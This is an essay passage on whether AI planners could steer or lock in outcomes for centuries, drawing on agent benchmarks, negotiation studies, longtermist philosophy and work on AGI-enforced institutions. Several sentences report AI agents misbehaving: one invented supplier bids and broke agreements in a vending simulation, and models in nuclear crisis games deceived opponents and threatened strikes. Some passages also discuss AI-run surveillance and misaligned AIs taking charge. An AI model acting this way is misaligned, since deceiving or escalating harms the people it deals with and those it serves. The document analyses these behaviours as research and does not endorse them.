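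### Language models in long-running tasks

Programs such as Ataraxos each play one game. The general-purpose models that someone might ask to manage a company or a campaign have done worse when a task involves hundreds of decisions. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had four of these models play Civilization VI, in which players build rival empires and a game can last 300 turns or more. The models won 3 of 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents, and all three wins were on the easier of two maps.

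In all 20 defeats, the model could have found out at least 20 turns before the end that a rival was close to winning. The instructions advised checking every 20 turns, but the models checked only every 30 to 75, and in eight defeats they did not check during the last 20 turns. They also carried out only 48% to 66% of their own short-term plans within ten turns, counting partly completed plans as half. They may have been right to drop some of the others.

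These failures happened because the models did not check information available to them or did not carry out their own decisions, not because of chaos. Reminders might fix much of this, and newer models have replaced those in the test, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The results are therefore better evidence about the agents of early 2026 than about any lasting limit.

Business simulations have also shown a gap between AI models and skilled people. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with failed deliveries. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 started with $500 and finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times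 as much.

### When rivals have planners too

If two copies of Stockfish play each other, nobody can say in advance which will win, and they will often draw. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a gap in ability, so it doesn't predict the outcome when planners are equally capable. In the model with 601 exchanges, suppose the weaker side gets an AI that cuts the stronger side's chance of winning each exchange from 55% to 51%. The stronger side's chance of winning overall then falls from 99% to 69%. If the weaker side catches up completely, that chance falls to 50%.

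A rival can also choose to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, each player secretly picks heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Someone who decides by tossing a coin will win half the time on average, even against a superintelligence. Good play in Stratego also requires a lot of randomness, but working out how often to bluff is much harder, so a better player can still win. Two equally good planners would both know how often to bluff, and neither could gain by thinking harder about the other's next move.

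In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, some represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer was Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer was also Opus, though the goods in the two groups may have differed.

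The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were losing. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 was balanced. So people may fail to respond to a better planner because they don't know it is beating them. A rival with a planner of similar strength would be more likely to spot a small change and undo it.

More capable models do not always get more from a negotiation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 made more balanced deals that left more of the gains to the seller, so a company that used it as a buyer would not necessarily pay less. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth was crucial to success in a large competition between AI negotiators, while dominance helped agents claim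 a larger share of the value in the deals they made. Unlike chess players, negotiators can both gain from a deal, and either can respond to an aggressive opening by leaving to deal with someone else.

Andon Labs also runs a version of its vending test in which models compete in the same place and can trade with each other. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had made about $4,000 more on average when it ran the business alone. One round is little evidence, but competition for the same customers would probably reduce earnings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5's methods included inventing bids from suppliers and breaking agreements with the other agents. Rivals that expected such behaviour would have less reason to make agreements.

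Two capable planners may also anticipate each other well and still end up in a war that leaves both worse off. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, anticipated their actions and tried to deceive them. They threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than people do in the same scenarios, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 446*.

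## Can an outcome be held in place for centuries?

A planner that gets the outcome it wants, even against capable rivals, still has to stop later events from undoing it. Suppose it installs a government that has a 1% chance of falling each year. That government has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

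| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To be 99% sure of a thousand years, the planner has to get the yearly risk down to about 1 in 100,000.

The table also assumes that the planner knows the risk. Suppose the government is equally likely to be fragile, with a yearly risk of 1 in 100, or sturdy, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. It then has about a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, almost entirely because it might be sturdy. A planner that wants to be 99% sure the government will last that long must be at least 99% sure that it is sturdy, and the only direct way to test that is to observe it for centuries.

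### How effects wash out

Philosophers have discussed lasting effects mostly in arguments about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a common objection to working on a better future, that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a strong version in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He thinks we are never justified in believing that an action we take now will have a non-negligible good influence on events more than a billion years away.

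An effect can wash out by disappearing, or it can last but become impossible to predict. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the second case. An altruist in the model receives information about each action's effects, and this information is noisier for effects further in the future.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), gives a simple formula for how an effect fades. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to pass a law protecting the press. A coup might later abolish the law. Or the country might have passed the same law thirty years later without the campaign, as the Ugandans who received no grants eventually caught up with those who did. After either event, the campaign no longer makes any difference. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is

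e^(−rt).

If the campaign initially raised the chance of having the law by 50 percentage points, and r is 1% a year, the difference falls to 18 points after one century, 7 after two and 0.3 after five.

Tarsney uses the formula to ask whether $1 million would do more good spent on preventing human extinction or on health programmes in poor countries. He assumes that the extinction work would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity then spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the extinction work does more good as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012 a year. His other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so the true thresholds could be much easier to meet.

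In the model with space travel, cutting r from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes work to prevent extinction about 10,000 times as valuable. The effect lasts ten times as long, and humanity settles about a thousand times as much space in that time.

But Tarsney's thresholds are for a different goal from fixing an outcome. If the stakes are large enough, a change in probability of 2 in 100 trillion can be worthwhile, but it is far too small for a planner who wants near-certainty. Tarsney also suspects that r is higher for institutions and social values than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. Institutions and values are the kind of thing most people imagine an AI would try to fix.

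Tarsney thinks ignorance, not weakness, stops us from influencing the far future. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the exact chance of every consequence of every possible action. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people and institutions, and persuade them to follow it by including revolutionary theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true.

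In Tarsney's example, a writer who knows almost as much as Laplace's intelligence redirects civilisation with one book, which would be a very small change with a very large effect. No AI inside the world could know that much. The example makes it plausible that better knowledge would bring more influence over the future, but it doesn't show how much influence an AI with merely excellent forecasts would have. Readers might also accept the book's theorems and ignore its advice.

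### Cluelessness

Other philosophers worry that the effects of our actions don't fade at all, and that we have no idea what they will be. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit called Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller retells the story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* and adds that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century could count Hitler among them.

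Lenman used the story against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If he is right, we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so a consequentialist can hardly ever know which act is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) lists several replies, including that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born.

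Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains how an ordinary act can have such large effects. If a man stops to help an old lady across the road, the rest of the day happens slightly earlier or later for both of them and for the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

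Some earlier philosophers thought that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow with each generation. She also argues that the good and bad effects cancel out only partly. If an act has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 80 times the size of any one effect.

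Even so, Greaves thinks we can usually ignore these effects when we decide what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is another in which not helping her does. We have no reason to believe one more than the other, so neither should influence the choice. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

She takes complex cluelessness more seriously. It arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria saves children's lives and in doing so changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign-funded health care might also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own government. These arguments aren't matched by equal and opposite ones, so we can't assume that they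 cancel out.

Shiller doubts that most ordinary acts change history much. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles properly, every card is still equally likely to end up on top. Shiller argues that truly random events, if they are common, shuffle history similarly. Richard's mercy may have changed the chance that Hitler himself would be born without changing the chance of someone just like him. Broad political outcomes would then have nearly the same probabilities whatever Richard did, although the details would differ. Shiller accepts that we don't know whether nature contains truly random events.

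### Which of these problems could better foresight solve?

Better foresight would help most with complex cluelessness. With more data and better models, an AI might answer factual questions such as whether saving children's lives makes a population larger, or whether foreign clinics weaken local politics. No forecast can settle whether a larger population is good, but a planner with a definite goal doesn't need to answer that question.

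Simple cluelessness is much harder to remove. To work out who will exist in a hundred years because of a short delay at a road crossing, an AI would have to track tiny differences in traffic, weather and biology far past the point where chaos makes them unpredictable. Until it can do that, it can, like us, ignore such effects when making a decision, but it can't use them to choose a distant outcome.

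Foresight might tell a planner which laws are hard to overturn, and so which changes have a low r, but it doesn't by itself stop a coup. If Shiller is right, even someone who knew all the probabilities could rarely shift a broad outcome through an ordinary act, because later random events would reshuffle the results. The planner would have to find an act that leads to something that prevents this reshuffling.

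### How AI might preserve a goal

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't say how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

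The institution first has to record its goal in enough detail. A written constitution is a poor record, because its writers could not anticipate every case and nobody can ask them about new ones. The institution could instead store an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, including in unusual cases. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the American constitution.

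It then has to keep that record intact, which computers can do extremely well. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage in a year. If the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and restores them all to the majority version, the yearly chance of losing the original is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the institution has to spread them around the world.

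The AIs also have to want to carry out the goal. Ensuring that they do is the alignment problem, which nobody had solved when Finnveden and colleagues were writing. They think an institution with no serious competitors would face an easier version of it, because human-level AIs would be enough. The institution could also take as long as it liked to examine how these AIs think, since it could ban any faster or cheaper rivals. If people fail to solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, not a return to ordinary human politics.

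A loyal AI might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about a changing world and what it learns might alter its values. Accurate copies don't prevent this, since a program can run without errors and still reach a conclusion that the institution's founders would have hated. The institution could guard against this by often resetting its AIs to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each, and see whether they agree. If an argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

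Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation in a century. That is roughly 1 in a million a year, well below the 1 in 100,000 needed to last a thousand years. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, and a civilisation of AIs could run on nuclear power instead.

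To deal with human enemies, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person on Earth. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people all the time would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be under 1% of that output. The institution might need much less surveillance if it only had to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

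Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting outsiders solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. They are also unsure about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting everything stagnate. Over much longer periods, it could meet a stronger alien civilisation or run out of usable energy.

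The paper makes a good case that a world government with loyal AIs could last a very long time, but it assumes that this government already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. That is the greatest difficulty for anyone hoping to use a small change, because someone would have to form the government first.

### MacAskill's mechanisms

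MacAskill accepts much of this argument and adds other ways in which the future could become fixed. Some would give people more control over what comes after them:

- Leaders could stop dying, or make digital copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind.
- People could choose the values of the beings they create, most of which would probably be AIs. A dictator who designed the population to be loyal would not need to spy on it.
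- People could rewrite their own minds. For example, a religious zealot might remove the ability to doubt.

Others would remove sources of disruption. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything that can be invented, new technology can no longer upset the existing order. If one country or group dominates the world, it faces no outside competition. And if defence becomes much easier than attack, even fairly weak groups could keep what they have.

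MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good or bad they are. It falls when an event rules some of them out.

This is MacAskill's personal estimate, which he doesn't derive from a model. Reducing the variance by a third shrinks the typical gap between a possible future and the average one by only about 18% (√(2/3) ≈ 0.82). The estimate could equally describe a one-in-three chance that everything important gets settled and a two-in-three chance that nothing does. Events can also settle the future without anyone having chosen the result.

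### Extending power a little at a time

A government could secure a thousand years of rule in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth for good. Finnveden and his co-authors also think that stability could grow gradually, which would spread out the resources needed and give rulers time to develop better technology.

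Ten periods that double in this way add up to 10,230 years. But if the leaders have a 95% chance of getting through each one, their chance of getting through all ten is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 99% chance overall, they need about a 99.9% chance in each period.

To keep a steady 95% chance of surviving each period, the leaders have to keep lowering their yearly risk of falling, because each period is twice as long as the one before. That risk has to drop from about 1 in 200 in the first period to about 1 in 100,000 in the tenth. Even if they manage this, they will almost certainly fall eventually, since the chance of getting through a hundred periods is about 0.6%.

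To avoid ever failing, the leaders have to make each period safer than the last. Suppose the chance of failure is 5% in the first period and halves in each period after that, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. Their chance of never failing is then about 90%. If each period is also twice as long as the last, the yearly risk must fall by a factor of four from one period to the next. Better technology might allow this for a while, but nobody has shown that it could continue. Most of the remaining danger comes in the first few periods, when the leaders have had the least time to prepare.

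AGI could also make those early years more dangerous. Finnveden and his co-authors expect it to speed up technological and political change, so each year would bring far more turmoil. If ten years' worth of events happen in one, a yearly risk of 1% becomes nearly 10%. They argue that leaders would therefore have to invest in stability just to stay in power for the rest of their lives.

### A small choice or constant enforcement?

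MacAskill thinks the decisive moment could come long before the technology for permanent control exists, and suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived for about 250 years, modified but recognisable. If the United States is first to build superintelligence, and AIs then enforce institutions based on the same ideas, the founders will have influenced the very distant future in a direction they would have liked.

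A few dozen people writing a document as short as the US Constitution is a small change by most standards. But it lasted because voters, judges and soldiers kept supporting it. In MacAskill's scenario, its survival also depends on the engineers who will one day build the AIs. The founders could not have been anywhere near 99% sure that all these people would cooperate. The constitution France adopted in 1791 lasted about a year.

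A planner might do better if it knew that a durable institution was about to form. Suppose several countries are drafting a treaty that AIs will enforce for centuries. Changing one clause takes a few words, and the AIs then keep it in force. MacAskill gives a more distant example in which people begin to settle other star systems and find them easy to defend. Whoever gets a system first can keep it indefinitely, so a single decision about whether to auction the systems or let people claim them could affect who holds power for millions of years.

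These cases are like adding a few balls to Pólya's urn before the first draw, since a small change is enough only because a large process is about to amplify it. They are the most believable way for a small change to have an effect that lasts for centuries. But the planner can't create such an opportunity for every outcome it might want. The other people drafting the treaty would also know how much each clause mattered, so they would probably read each one very carefully.

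Constant enforcement is a large change by both measures, because an institution that watches billions of people and controls every serious weapon changes a huge number of variables, and changes some of them a great deal. It also relies much less on foresight than a small early change would, because it can respond to threats as they appear. A ruler could start such a system with one command, but only if somebody had already built the AIs and weapons to carry it out. Similarly, the forecaster could break a bank with one sentence only because the depositors already trusted her.

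A small early choice may also depend on constant enforcement. For the treaty's clause to last a thousand years, something has to defend it for that long. Someone who slips in the clause avoids this work only because the treaty's other supporters are willing to do it.

### Upheaval and rivals

History gives little reason to expect anything political to last this long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that few past events have proven effects on the distant future, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: The scope of longtermism*. He cites Japan's bombed cities and also Vietnam's, where researchers could detect no effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later.

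MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always ends up in one slot. Past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue forever. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks lasting stability is impossible, but it doesn't show that history will settle soon. Nor does it show that anyone could choose the outcome, since the person who spins a roulette wheel usually can't choose the slot.

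Finnveden and his co-authors discuss why past states fell, including invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. But removing one may not help much while the others remain. If four independent dangers each have a 1% chance of bringing down a regime in a given year, the regime will last about 25 years on average, and eliminating one danger raises this to only about 33. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. To reduce its total risk of collapse to 1 in 100,000 a year, a regime has to make every one of these dangers extremely unlikely.

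Rivals are the hardest of these dangers to remove, because they can improve too. MacAskill's main answer is that they may not keep up, because AI progress could accelerate so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive. The leading country or alliance could then protect its position. That is possible, but rivals who expected the result to be permanent would have an unusually strong reason to act before that happened.

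If neither side wins, strong defences could still preserve the balance of power. MacAskill admits that earlier periods of strong defence, such as the age of castles, ended when someone found a better way to attack. Two countries could also sign a treaty and build AIs to enforce it on both. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AIs work internally. Such a treaty might last for centuries, but its terms would be a compromise that neither country would have chosen alone.
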